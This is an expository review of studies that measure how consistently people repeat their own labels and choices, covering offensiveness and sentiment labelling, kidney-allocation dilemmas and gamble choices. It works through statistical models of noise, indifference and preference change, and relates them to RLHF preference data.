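*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes researchers for promoting pairwise preferences for summarization and language modeling without evaluating their reliability. The criticism overlooks OpenAI's measurements of agreement between labelers in both areas, but it is fair about self-agreement.

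Some later work has come close to a retest. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) presents consistency tests for language models that judge responses, and a smaller human study for comparison. The researchers showed people each pair in both orders, but gave the two orders to different annotators so that nobody could repeat an answer from memory. A disagreement between annotators could therefore come from the order, from their different tastes or from one person's indecision. Time and money are also obstacles. The researchers estimated that running their full set of tests with human experts would take 100 days and cost about $82,000.

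Companies could get retests more cheaply by adding duplicates to ordinary labeling work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls this self-consistency monitoring and works out mathematically how well the duplicates measure an annotator's quality. A company could tie pay to how often an annotator labels duplicates the same way, without needing experts to supply correct answers.

Self-agreement is a poor measure of care on its own. An annotator who always picks the longer response would get a perfect score without reading either one. Someone who reads carefully but is torn between two good responses would look unreliable. Paying annotators for consistency would also encourage them to remember their answers or adopt a simple rule, so the repeated pairs would reveal less about what they prefer.

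## Four text-labelling tasks repeated after two weeks

Researchers have run larger retests on other labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a post is offensive. In these tasks people choose a category instead of stating a preference, but the retests help show how much of the disagreement between people could come from each person's own inconsistency.

Such retests are still rare. In September 2022, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of natural language processing research, for *Consistency is Key* (2025). Among more than 80,000 papers, they found 56 that reported self-agreement. Over half of the 56 were about machine translation, including the study in which students compared translations of TED talks. Many papers in the archive involve no annotation, so the share of annotation studies that report self-agreement must be higher than 56 in 80,000.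 When papers gave a reason for repeating items, it was usually quality control, and none considered that an inconsistent answer might reveal something about the item.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Very few had measured self-agreement, and one doubted that anyone ever had. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) is a recent exception. Two annotators judged whether uses of antithesis in research papers were annoying, and each saw 80 hidden repeats. One kept the same label on 61 of them (76 percent) and the other on 67 (84 percent).

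### The retest

Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 English items from each of four existing datasets. For the offence task, annotators decided whether a text was offensive, and for sentiment, whether it was positive, negative or objective. For entailment, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For anaphora, they decided whether an expression referred to something, as "it" does in "it fell over" but not in "it is raining". The researchers chose items on which the original annotators had often disagreed.

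The participants were American crowdworkers recruited through Prolific and invited back after two weeks. Of the 30 who began, 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks, which gave about 3,200 repeated judgments.

| Task | Possible answers | Self-agreement | Agreement between people | Kappa for self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 2 | 74.4% | 68.3% | 0.27 |
| Sentiment | 3 | 69.2% | 63.6% | 0.17 |
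| Entailment | 3 | 72.6% | 58.6% | 0.28 |
| Anaphora | 2 | 80.5% | 76.2% | 0.22 |
| Overall | | 74.2% | 66.7% | 0.23 |

People therefore changed about a quarter of their labels. Every annotator's self-agreement was between 67.5 and 81.5 percent, so a few careless workers can't explain the changes. The 14 people who dropped out may have been less careful, in which case self-agreement for the full group would be lower.

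The researchers had expected offence and sentiment to depend more on personal views than entailment and anaphora, and so to have higher self-agreement. Instead, both self-agreement and agreement between people were higher for offence and anaphora. But those two tasks had only two possible answers, which makes it easier to repeat an answer by chance. Kappa, which corrects for this, was slightly higher for entailment than for offence, and higher for both than for anaphora. Kappa for agreement between people was only 0.04 overall.

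### Reading the two kinds of agreement together

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using both kinds of agreement to work out why annotators disagree. Their reliability-stability matrix can classify a whole dataset or a single item.

| | Low agreement between people | High agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-agreement** | Differing views | Straightforward item |
| **Low self-agreement** | Ambiguous or difficult item, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a shared change in values |

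The idea is that people with firm but different standards for offensiveness will each repeat their own answer, while people who can't tell what a text means will contradict themselves as well as each other. In the retest, 40 percent of items were classified as straightforward, 36.5 percent as ambiguous or difficult, and 14.5 percent as matters of differing views. The remaining 9 percent had high agreement between people but low self-agreement.

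To test the scheme, two postdoctoral researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and resolved disagreements by discussing them with a third. Their labels did not predict the two agreement scores (p = 0.26), and Abercrombie and colleagues say the experiment failed to validate their theory.

This was a weak test, though. Before discussion, the two experts agreed poorly about which items were ambiguous and which were subjective, with kappa ranging from 0.02 for anaphora to 0.47 for entailment. The agreement scores for single items were also imprecise. Each item's self-agreement score came from only 16 people, so chance would give these scores a standard deviation of about 10 points even if every item had the same true value. The observed standard deviation was 16 points, so chance accounts for roughly two fifths of the variance. The scheme might do better with more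 annotators or more repeats.

Even with better data, the matrix could not separate noise from near-indifference, because either one lowers both kinds of agreement.

Annotators should rarely agree more with each other than with themselves. If answers are independent, average self-agreement can't be lower than agreement between people, because the gap equals twice a variance. But it can be lower when annotators change together. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Their second scores correlated with each other at 0.678, which was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second scores. They may have come to interpret the task the same way. However, the set included texts on which their first scores had differed by more than 50 points, and differences that large tend to shrink on a second scoring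 anyway.

### Correcting for self-disagreement

A simple model estimates how much of the disagreement between people comes from their own inconsistency. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, assume that each annotator has a primary label for an item, meaning the one they would give most often if they judged it attentively many times without remembering their earlier answers. On any occasion, they give a different label with probability e. (Gordon and colleagues call this the flip probability, which is not the same as a flip rate.)

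With two possible answers, the formula for the flip rate applies, with e in place of p:

1 − r = 2e(1 − e)

where r is self-agreement. In the offence task r is 0.744, which gives an e of about 15 percent.

Now take two annotators, and let u be the probability that their primary labels match. If they match, the annotators give the same answer when both labels are off or neither is, which has probability r. If their primary labels differ, they give the same answer only when exactly one label is off, which has probability 1 − r. The observed agreement between people, a, is therefore

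a = ur + (1 − u)(1 − r)

Solving for u gives

u = (a − (1 − r)) / (2r − 1) = (0.683 − 0.256) / 0.488 = 0.875

Under this model, annotators' underlying views agreed on 87.5 percent of the offence items, although their labels agreed on only 68.3 percent. About three fifths of the disagreement between labels would come from annotators departing from their own usual answers. The 87.5 percent estimate is sensitive to self-agreement. It would be about 91 percent if self-agreement were two points lower, and about 85 percent if it were two points higher.

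The model assumes that everyone has the same error rate on every item, that people are as likely to call an inoffensive text offensive as the reverse, and that errors are independent. All three assumptions are doubtful. For instance, if two annotators miss the same sarcasm, the formula counts their mistaken agreement as a shared view.

The same numbers are also consistent with nobody making errors. Suppose that every annotator is evenly torn on 51.2 percent of the items and has a firm view on the rest. Self-agreement is then 48.8 percent plus half of 51.2, or 74.4 percent, as observed. To match the observed agreement between people, firm views must agree 87.5 percent of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for settled views with frequent slips, but the 87.5 percent now describes less than half of the items, and annotators have no underlying view to recover on the others. Self-agreement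 and agreement between people can't distinguish the two cases.

Gordon and colleagues note that a changed answer may not be a mistake. For example, a fact-checker who reaches a different verdict on the same article probably hasn't made an error, since the verdict may depend on which parts of the article they focus on. Their correction still removes the less frequent answer. That is reasonable for estimating how many people would usually object to a moderation decision, but it would be a poor way to prepare labels for a reward model, which needs to learn that some choices are close.

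They applied the correction to a Google dataset of online comments that annotators had rated for toxicity. The dataset contained 100,696 repeated judgments, so they could let e vary with how much annotators disagreed about a comment. The average e was about 12 percent. In one group of contested comments, annotators contradicted themselves on 29.1 percent of repeats, which implies an e of 17.6 percent.

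Gordon and colleagues also checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times. They took the person's most common answer as the primary label, then measured an idealised model's accuracy against both the single labels and the primary labels. Correcting the single labels with the method closed 27 percent of the gap between the two results.

The 74.4 percent self-agreement is probably too low to apply to RLHF, because Abercrombie and colleagues chose hard items and people would probably repeat themselves more often on an ordinary mixture. The choice of figure matters when estimating how often the underlying preferences of OpenAI's summary labelers agreed. Their labels agreed 72 percent of the time, which would imply 95 percent agreement in underlying preferences if their self-agreement were 74.4 percent, but 81 percent if it were 85 percent.

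### Hate speech in two languages

*Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) reports an earlier retest that did not select items for disagreement. German speakers who were fluent in English labelled 96 texts, half in German and half in English, as hateful or not hateful. Two to eight weeks later, they labelled the same texts again, with half of them now in the other language.

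The analysis covers the 22 people who passed every attention check in both rounds. Their self-agreement was 74.5 percent, almost the same as in the later study, and their agreement with each other was 64.2 percent. The correction gives 79 percent agreement between underlying views, compared with 87.5 percent for the offence task. The lower figure would be consistent with lasting disagreement about what counts as hateful, though the groups of annotators and the texts also differ between the two tasks.

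People repeated 76.9 percent of their labels when the language changed and 72.3 percent when it stayed the same. The researchers had expected people to be less consistent when the language changed, because they tend to find offensive words weaker in a second language.

Individuals' self-agreement varied much more than in the four-task study, from 20 to 91.6 percent. Twenty percent is far below the 50 percent that coin tosses would produce, so neither indecision nor random clicking explains it well. Without the person who scored 20 percent, the average would be about 77 percent. Supervision may also matter, as the researchers mention an earlier study of abusive language in which experts worked under closer supervision and had a self-agreement kappa of 0.89, compared with 0.49 here.

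### How long to wait before asking again

Of the 56 papers in the review, 15 gave too little information to work out the interval. Most of the others repeated items within a single session, when annotators could still remember their first answers.

If the offence annotators had remembered and repeated half of their answers and judged the rest afresh, their measured self-agreement would have been 87.2 percent instead of 74.4, and the corrected agreement between their underlying views would have been 75 percent instead of 87.5. A short interval before the retest therefore makes annotators' views look more settled and more different from each other than they are.

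Two studies varied the interval, and both found that consistency fell with time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers rate 180 words and phrases twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. People changed their rating on 37 percent of repeats, and did so more often as the interval grew. Most changes were small, averaging 1.27 points, so few would correspond to a reversal between two responses. The chatbot users' three-day interval was at the long end of this range, but some may still have remembered their first choices.

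Li, Ge and colleagues (2010), in *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags*, tested longer intervals on a more technical task, linking the words of Chinese sentences to their English translations. They measured annotators' self-agreement with an F-score, which is 100 percent when both rounds contain the same links. The score was 98.2 percent after one week, 97.1 percent after two weeks and 94.5 percent after a month. The share of inconsistent links therefore roughly tripled between one week and one month, though Li and colleagues give no margin of error.

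The hate-speech retest, by contrast, showed no further decline between two and eight weeks. This evidence is weak because each of the 22 annotators returned only once, so differences between people could hide an effect of time. Harvey and colleagues recommend retests to distinguish ambiguity from subjectivity, but note that there is still no agreed interval between tests.

Waiting longer reduces the effect of memory but gives people more time to change their standards. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) gave 25 people 30 dialogues each and asked them to identify attempts at social influence, such as pressure on a teenager. The annotators spent about two weeks on other dialogues and then labelled the first 30 again from scratch. They changed many of their answers, some in a consistent direction. They moved towards describing the consequences of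 giving in as possible instead of certain in 335 cases, and towards certain instead of possible in 74.

Random slips would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Markiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the change to learning, since the later answers were usually more detailed and experts also identified more consequences. Annotators could ask questions about the task in a session between the rounds, which may have contributed. Treating the first labels as correct in a retest would count this learning as error.

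## Kidney-allocation choices repeated over many sessions

A single retest can show that someone's answer changed, but not whether the new answer will last. Two studies of kidney allocation gave people the same choices in up to ten sessions. In each choice, participants read about two patients and decided which should get the only available kidney. The researchers wanted to know whether people's moral judgments are stable enough to train AI systems on.

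### Up to ten sessions in two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports the earlier and smaller of the two studies. Participants saw mostly new pairs of patients in each session, but a few pairs appeared in every session. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the same survey and describes its procedure. Participants made about 60 choices per session, knowing that the patient they turned down would probably stay on dialysis and die within a year. After each choice, a window asked them to confirm their decision or go back, so wrong clicks are unlikely to explain many of the changes.

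On contested scenarios, people changed their answers 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. Individual rates varied around these averages by 14 to 15 points, so some people hardly ever changed an answer while others often did. Changes were more common when people took longer to respond and when the decision was harder.

Choices in the survey as a whole must have been fairly stable. Sheraz and colleagues fitted a separate model to some of each person's choices, and the models correctly predicted about 92 percent of the rest in a dataset of 30 people and 90 percent in one of 80 people. If repeat answers are independent, this accuracy implies that people would flip on at most about 15 percent of pairs in the first dataset and 18 percent in the second.

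These choices resemble RLHF comparisons in form, with two options, no ties and often no correct answer. But kidney participants see every relevant fact in a short list, while chatbot annotators have to find the differences by reading. An annotator may notice a factual error on Monday and miss it on Thursday, which can hardly happen with a list of patient facts. On the other hand, kidney participants have to weigh things that are hard to compare, such as one patient's children against another's years of waiting. The kidney flip rates are therefore a poor guide to flip rates for chatbot preferences. The methods are more useful, though some work only because a few numbers describe each patient completely.

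### Six scenarios, each shown twice per session

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The analysis covers only the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions, of whom 318 completed at least four and 132 completed all five. This excludes two thirds of the people who passed the checks, and those who stayed may have been more careful than the rest. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average and took 22 minutes for 60 choices.

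Eight facts described each patient, including their number of dependent children, the years of life they would gain and their past violent crimes. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session. The order of the facts and each patient's side of the screen varied at random, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

In the two easiest scenarios, nearly all the facts favoured the same patient. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each patient. In one of these, patient A had waited nine years to patient B's seven, could work longer hours after the transplant and had no criminal record. Patient B had two convictions for violent crimes, but had four dependants to patient A's two and would gain 15 years of life to patient A's 10.

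For each scenario, the researchers calculated how often a person chose their most frequently chosen patient, and called this share response stability. On average, people departed from their usual choice about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so least often in the two easy scenarios.

These percentages are lower than the corresponding flip rates. Someone who departs from their usual choice in one of eight presentations has a departure rate of 12.5 percent, but 7 of the 28 possible pairs of their answers differ, so their flip rate is 25 percent. With eight presentations, an average departure rate of 6 percent corresponds to a flip rate between 7 and 13 percent, and an average of 20 percent to one between 23 and 37 percent, depending on whether the departures are spread evenly or concentrated in a few people. Response stability also makes undecided people look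 more consistent than they are, because the usual choice is whichever answer they happened to give more often. A person who tossed a coin every time would score about 64 percent on average over eight presentations.

The researchers then looked for what predicted stability. They used each person's choices on the other scenarios to estimate how much weight the person gave to each fact, then used these weights to score the two patients in each repeated scenario. People were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, and also if they spread their weight over more facts or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes aren't just "random noise".

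The differences between scenarios support this. If lapses of attention were equally common on all six scenarios, they could explain departures on at most about 6 percent of presentations, the average departure rate for the most stable scenario. Most departures on the hardest scenario would need another explanation, and near-indifference is the obvious candidate. The differences between people are weaker evidence. Someone who clicks at random will have estimated weights close to zero, so every pair of patients will appear to have close scores. Their weight will also seem spread over many facts, because no single fact predicts their choices.

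### Comparing flips within and across sessions

Repeating each scenario within a session as well as across sessions makes it possible to detect change separately from momentary error or indifference. Suppose someone chooses patient A with probability p in one session and q in another, and each answer is independent given these probabilities. Their flip rates within the two sessions are 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q). If we take one answer from each session, the flip rate is

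p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

Subtracting the average of the two within-session rates leaves

(p − q)²

The extra flip rate across sessions therefore equals the square of the change in the person's choice probability. If the probability stays the same, there are no extra flips, however inconsistent the person is.

| Person | p | q | Flips within sessions | Flips across sessions | Extra flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
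| Firm view, occasional slips | 0.9 | 0.9 | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| Evenly torn | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Weakened preference | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 44% | 4 points |
| Reversed view, occasional slips | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18% | 82% | 64 points |

Small changes are hard to detect this way. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 adds only 4 points, so a study would need many repeats to distinguish it from chance. The comparison also can't separate noise from near-indifference, because both cause flips within a session without adding more across sessions.

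Memory can make a person's preferences seem to change between sessions when they haven't. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose either patient, and they remember and repeat a fifth of their answers within a session but none from earlier sessions. Their flip rate would be 40 percent within a session and 50 percent across sessions, and that 10-point gap would look like a shift of about 0.32 in their choice probability. Shuffling the facts and swapping the patients' sides reduces this risk, but people may still remember a striking detail, such as two violent crimes.

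Extra flips don't show that a change lasted, either. Someone may be more forgiving of past crimes when they are in a good mood. With several sessions, researchers can check whether the extra flips depend on which sessions they compare. If a person's choice probability varies from day to day around a fixed average, extra flips should be about as common between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones. If the person changed their mind once, extra flips should appear only when a session before the change is compared with one after it.

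Keswani and colleagues don't report the two flip rates separately. Their stability score combines all presentations, so people who behave very differently can get the same score. Over four sessions, a person who changes their mind once, halfway through, scores 50 percent. So does a person who chooses A once and B once in every session, although only the second person flips within a session. The data are public, and the 404 participants completed 1,662 sessions, which should provide almost 10,000 within-session repeats. That would be enough to estimate well how much of the instability comes from people changing their minds.

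### Testing whether a person's weights changed

The researchers tested for change by fitting a separate logistic regression to each person's choices in each session. This model uses the same formula as Bradley-Terry but calculates each patient's score from the eight facts. Fitting it to a session's 60 choices gives an estimate of how much each fact mattered to that person at the time.

They then generated 10,000 random pairs of patients and used the models from two of the person's sessions to predict a choice for each pair. They corrected the share of matching predictions for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. A score of 1 means the two models always predict the same choice. Finally, they checked whether the score fell as the time between sessions increased.

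The models matched slightly less well as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. The correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but time explains little of the variation in how well the models matched. Some of the correlation may come from differences between people rather than changes within them, because only people who completed many sessions could contribute the longest gaps.

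With eight weights estimated from 60 choices, a person with fixed but slightly inconsistent preferences would get somewhat different weights in each session, so a mismatch between two sessions isn't by itself evidence of change. The differences would be larger for less consistent people, which probably helps explain why people with unstable answers also tended to have unstable models (the correlation was 0.65).

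A simulation can show how much difference to expect from estimation error alone. Schurr, Reznik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition*, had 90 people do seven psychological tasks every week for 12 weeks. The researchers fitted models to each week's answers and to answers from simulated people whose characteristics never changed. The estimates were almost perfectly stable for the simulated people but not for the real ones, so some of the real variation was not due to having too few answers. A similar simulation for the kidney study would show how closely the models fitted to two sessions should match if a person's preferences stayed the same.

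Keswani and colleagues also divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median on both response stability and model stability. The 147 people who were stable on both measures tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on, and gave more weight to the one that mattered most to them. The 49 people with stable answers but unstable models did the same. The 55 people with unstable answers but stable models continued to use many facts in much the same way, as we would expect from people who were torn.

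The remaining 153 people were unstable on both measures. The researchers report that these people changed their weights substantially, citing a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total change in weights. But this total adds up squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall and would rise steadily even if every change were an estimation error. These people also answered faster than those with unstable answers and stable models, which fits careless responding at least as well as repeated reconsideration.

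### Predicting later choices

Instability made people's choices harder to predict. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on each person's own choices, one of them based on Bradley-Terry, and a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's choices pooled. The Bradley-Terry network's error rate was 16 points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, but its error rates were higher than the Bradley-Terry network's in every group.

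Slips and near-indifference also make choices unpredictable, so this doesn't show that preferences changed. A better test is whether predictions get worse with time. The researchers trained the Bradley-Terry network on a single session and tested it on all later ones. For the least stable group, prediction errors increased significantly with the number of choices made since the training session if that session was the first, third or fourth, but not if it was the second (p = 0.06).

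The increase in error over later choices was small compared with the difference between groups. In the researchers' regression for networks trained on the first session, the error rate rises from about 27 percent at the tenth later choice to 31 percent at the two-hundredth in the least stable group, and from about 15 to 17 percent in the most stable group. Most of the extra error in the least stable group was therefore present from the start, as we would expect if people were mainly careless or torn. Even the 4-point rise may not reflect new preferences, since errors would also increase if people tired of the task and answered more randomly in later sessions.

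### Which judgment should an AI system follow?

Suppose a participant considers all eight facts in the first session, but by the fifth looks mainly at how many children each patient has. An AI system trained on her choices could follow her earlier judgments, her later ones or some average. Keswani and colleagues argue that it should follow legitimate changes, such as those from reflection or experience with the task, and ignore arbitrary ones, such as those from fatigue.

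The researchers accept that the same change in a participant's choices could have two explanations. She may be tired and saving effort, in which case her first-session choices better represent her considered view. Or she may have started without a clear view and worked out over many examples that children matter most to her, in which case her later choices should count. For people whose answers stay inconsistent, the researchers suggest continuing to ask until a settled preference forms. But if those people are deliberately judging each case on its own terms, a system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

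The choice of training method depends on why people's choices changed. Giving more weight to recent labels, as the version of DPO for drifting preferences does, makes sense if people have reconsidered. If they are tired, it gives the most weight to their least careful answers. The AI system may also have partly shaped the latest preference, a possibility that Carroll, Foote and colleagues include in their model of changing preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't settle the matter from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

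If a model fits the later choices better, that does not show that the person was thinking more clearly. Someone who looks at one fact is easier to predict than someone who weighs eight, whether she simplified out of conviction or boredom. Practice can also make choices more predictable. In one of Schurr and colleagues' tasks, people chose between a small sum of money now and a larger sum later. Over the weeks, their choices became less random and they became more willing to wait. The researchers attribute both trends to practice, and both could occur without anyone thinking harder about the value of patience.

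Kidney participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each fact had influenced them. People with stable answers gave ratings that differed most from the weights fitted to their choices. They used few facts but reported that more mattered, so they may have been taking a shortcut that didn't fully reflect their values. The evidence is weak, though, because the difference between groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) and did not appear when participants ranked the facts or described their strategy in words.

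In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) tested more directly whether people change their moral judgments for reasons. They asked people whether someone should sacrifice one life to save five in six dilemmas, then repeated the questions twice, about a week apart. Between the first two rounds, 288 participants reversed 14 percent of their judgments and moved about another 11 percent to or from the neutral midpoint.

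The odds of a reversal between the second and third rounds were about five times as high when the person had already reversed between the first and second. Being torn would produce this pattern, because someone who is evenly divided on a dilemma is likely to keep switching. If the reversals were well-considered changes of mind, most of them should have lasted.

In the third round, 16 percent of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about at least one. These people accounted for 19 percent of the reversals between the first two rounds, little more than their share of the group. An AI system that always adopted the latest answer to these dilemmas would mostly be following reversals by people who reported no such change of mind.

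## Repeated choices between gambles

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) had people bet small amounts of real money to measure how much each person valued money. People sometimes answered the same question differently when asked again, and they varied more when the two options were close in value.

Gambles suit retests because a few numbers describe each one completely, so a researcher can set how close two gambles are or make one better than the other in every respect. Researchers can't control the differences between two chatbot responses as precisely.

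### How often people reverse a choice

Camerer (1989), in *An Experimental Test of Several Generalized Utility Theories*, gave business students 12 pairs of gambles and repeated one of the pairs. Each pair had a safer and a riskier option. In one pair, the safer option was $5 for certain, and the riskier option was an 80 percent chance of $5, a 10 percent chance of $10 and a 10 percent chance of nothing. Both options are worth $5 on average. Students could not answer that they were indifferent.

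The students reversed their choice on 31.6 percent of 348 repeats. Those who played one of the gambles for real money were no more consistent than those who received a flat $2, so a lack of motivation probably wasn't the main cause. Swapping the gambles' positions on the page made no detectable difference either.

Students reversed their choices less often when the repeat came soon after the original, probably because they remembered some of their recent answers. The reversal rate was 13.3 percent when the repeat came immediately after the original, although there were only 30 such cases, and 24.1 percent with up to three other pairs in between. These figures imply a rate of about 35 percent for the 236 repeats that were further apart.

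Camerer also told 80 students which of their choices they would play for money, and let them change that choice. Only two did, whereas about 25 would have if they had reversed as often as in the retest. Inviting people to revise an answer is therefore a poor substitute for asking the question again.

Other experiments found lower rates. Starmer and Sugden found 26.5 percent, according to Camerer. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) had 155 people choose between the same gambles four times in one session. Participants gave the same answer in 80.7 percent of comparisons, a flip rate of 19.3 percent. Hey had earlier found a rate of about 10 percent with similar gambles, but he compared only consecutive rounds.

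Differences between the gambles used explain some of this range. Many of Camerer's pairs had equal average payoffs, which should make them hard to choose between. Spicer and colleagues used pairs with different average payoffs, and they dropped 11 people who too often chose a clearly worse gamble.

### Three models of an inconsistent choice

The simplest explanation is a tremble, a slip that is equally likely on every question. If someone prefers A and slips with probability e, then

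P(A over B) = 1 − e

and the flip rate is 2e(1 − e) for every pair, however easy the choice. A tremble is a pure case of noise around a settled preference.

In random utility models, errors become more common as the options approach equal value. Each option has a fixed value V, but the person perceives the difference with some random error:

P(A over B) = F((V(A) − V(B)) / σ)

Here σ is the amount of noise, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the values are equal. In the Bradley-Terry model, F is the logistic curve. The flip rate is 50 percent when the values are equal and falls towards zero as the difference between them grows.

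Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, describe one account of where such noise could come from, the drift diffusion model. Someone comparing two options receives a series of noisy impressions and keeps a running total, starting at zero. Each impression adds α(V(A) − V(B)) plus a random amount, where α is a constant. The person chooses A when the total reaches a threshold b, or B when it reaches −b. If the steps are very small and the noise has a variance of 1, this gives

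P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−2αb(V(A) − V(B)))

(The e in this formula is the mathematical constant, not an error rate.) A person with a higher threshold collects more evidence before choosing, so they reverse their choices less often.

Random preference models locate the chance in the ranking itself. Each time the question comes up, the person draws a way of valuing the options, u, from a range of possibilities, and then follows it without error:

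P(A over B) = probability that u(A) > u(B)

Economists, including Agranov and Ortoleva, often call this random utility as well.

One of their questions shows how a change in u can reverse a choice. The first gamble paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens with equal probability, and the second paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. Someone who cares only about the average would choose the second, which averages 55 tokens, compared with 47.75 for the first. A more cautious person, for whom every doubling of the prize is equally valuable, would choose the first, valuing it as much as a certain 45 tokens and the second as much as a certain 39. A participant who feels cautious on one occasion and bold on the next will reverse their choice without making a mistake either time.

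The models differ most when one option is better in every respect. A tremble would produce as many reversals in this case as in any other. In a random utility model, only the difference in value matters, so someone should often choose an option that is slightly worse in every respect. But in a random preference model, everyone who wants more money ranks the better option higher whatever their mood, so nobody reverses their choice.

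### Hard choices and obvious ones

Agranov and Ortoleva asked 80 students to choose between gambles in ten questions, and repeated each question at intervals during the session. In three questions, one gamble was at least as good as the other whatever happened, and sometimes better. In another three, one gamble was clearly more attractive but not better in every case. In the other four, neither gamble was obviously better.

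The researchers report the share of students who varied their answer over three repeats. When a student's answers vary, one differs from the other two, so two of the three pairs of answers disagree. The flip rate is therefore two thirds of the share who varied. On the hard questions, an average of about 46 percent of students varied, which gives a flip rate of about 30 percent.

| | No obvious winner | One option clearly more attractive | One option better in every respect |
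|---|---|---|---|
| Tremble | 2e(1 − e) | 2e(1 − e) | 2e(1 − e) |
| Random utility | Up to 50% | Low if the values are far apart | Depends only on the difference in value |
| Random preference | Up to 50% | Low | 0% |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | about 30% | about 1% | about 2% |

A tremble model with the same error rate on every question cannot explain these results, because the rate would have to be about 19 percent on the hard questions and less than 1 percent on the others.

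A simple random utility model also has trouble explaining the variation. When one question offered 98 tokens or 103 tokens for certain, a difference of 25 cents, no student varied their choice. In a hard question whose average payoffs differed by 5.5 tokens, 45 percent did. The difference in average payoff can't explain this contrast. Even after the researchers allowed for each student's attitude to risk, differences in value predicted little of the variation.

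Random preference fits better, though it doesn't allow for the few students who sometimes chose the worse of two gambles that differed by half a token on average. Adding a small tremble would account for those choices.

The students' frequent reversals on the hard questions are less surprising. The researchers had used a pilot study to design these questions, aiming for gambles that divided people almost evenly. Such a split could mean that people had firm but different preferences, or that many were torn.

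The comparison between 98 and 103 tokens matters for reward models because it shows that a consistent preference can be weak. Everyone would choose the larger amount every time, but few people would care much about the extra 25 cents. Annotators might likewise always prefer a response with one typo corrected. A Bradley-Terry model would then assign the two versions very different rewards, even though the improvement is trivial. Two very different responses could get similar rewards if each is much better in some way and annotators can't decide which advantage matters more.

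The choice of error model can also affect predictions. Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, compared five error models in combination with theories of how people value gambles. The error model may matter more for predicting choices than the theory of value does.

### The true-and-error model

The three models describe how a single choice comes about. The true-and-error model uses repeated choices to estimate how many people hold each preference and how often they make errors. Birnbaum, its best-known advocate, traces it to a 1971 paper by Lichtenstein and Slovic, who needed a baseline for comparing two ways of evaluating lotteries.

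Suppose a share t of people truly prefer A and the rest truly prefer B. Each person answers against their true preference with probability e, independently on each occasion. If their true preferences stay the same, the four possible pairs of answers have these probabilities:

| First answer | Second answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | t(1 − e)² + (1 − t)e² |
| A | B | t(1 − e)e + (1 − t)e(1 − e) = e(1 − e) |
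| B | A | te(1 − e) + (1 − t)(1 − e)e = e(1 − e) |
| B | B | te² + (1 − t)(1 − e)² |

Someone who answers A and then B either truly prefers A and erred the second time, or truly prefers B and erred the first time. The probability of this pair of answers is e(1 − e) under either preference, so it does not depend on t.

If 32 percent of people reverse, we should therefore see 16 percent going each way. Then e(1 − e) = 0.16, and e is 0.2. The overall share of A answers now gives the true share. Calling that overall share a, we have a = t(1 − e) + (1 − t)e, or

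t = (a − e) / (1 − 2e)

If 62 percent of all answers were A, t would be (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 70 percent, so errors would have made the majority look smaller than it was.

When the two kinds of reversal are not equally common, something changed between the occasions. Let t₁ and t₂ be the true shares preferring A on the first and second occasion. People who answered A both times count equally towards both totals, so the difference between the two kinds of reversal is just the fall in the overall share of A answers:

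P(A then B) − P(B then A) = (1 − 2e)(t₁ − t₂)

Suppose t starts at 70 percent and a fifth of all people then change their true preference from A to B. With e at 0.2, 25.6 percent of people would choose A and then B, and 13.6 percent would choose B and then A, or about 26 and 14 people in a group of 100. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve, so even a change this large would be hard to confirm.

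For chatbot preferences, A would need a consistent meaning, such as the longer response in each pair. The lopsided changes in the dialogue-labelling study show this sort of imbalance in a different task.

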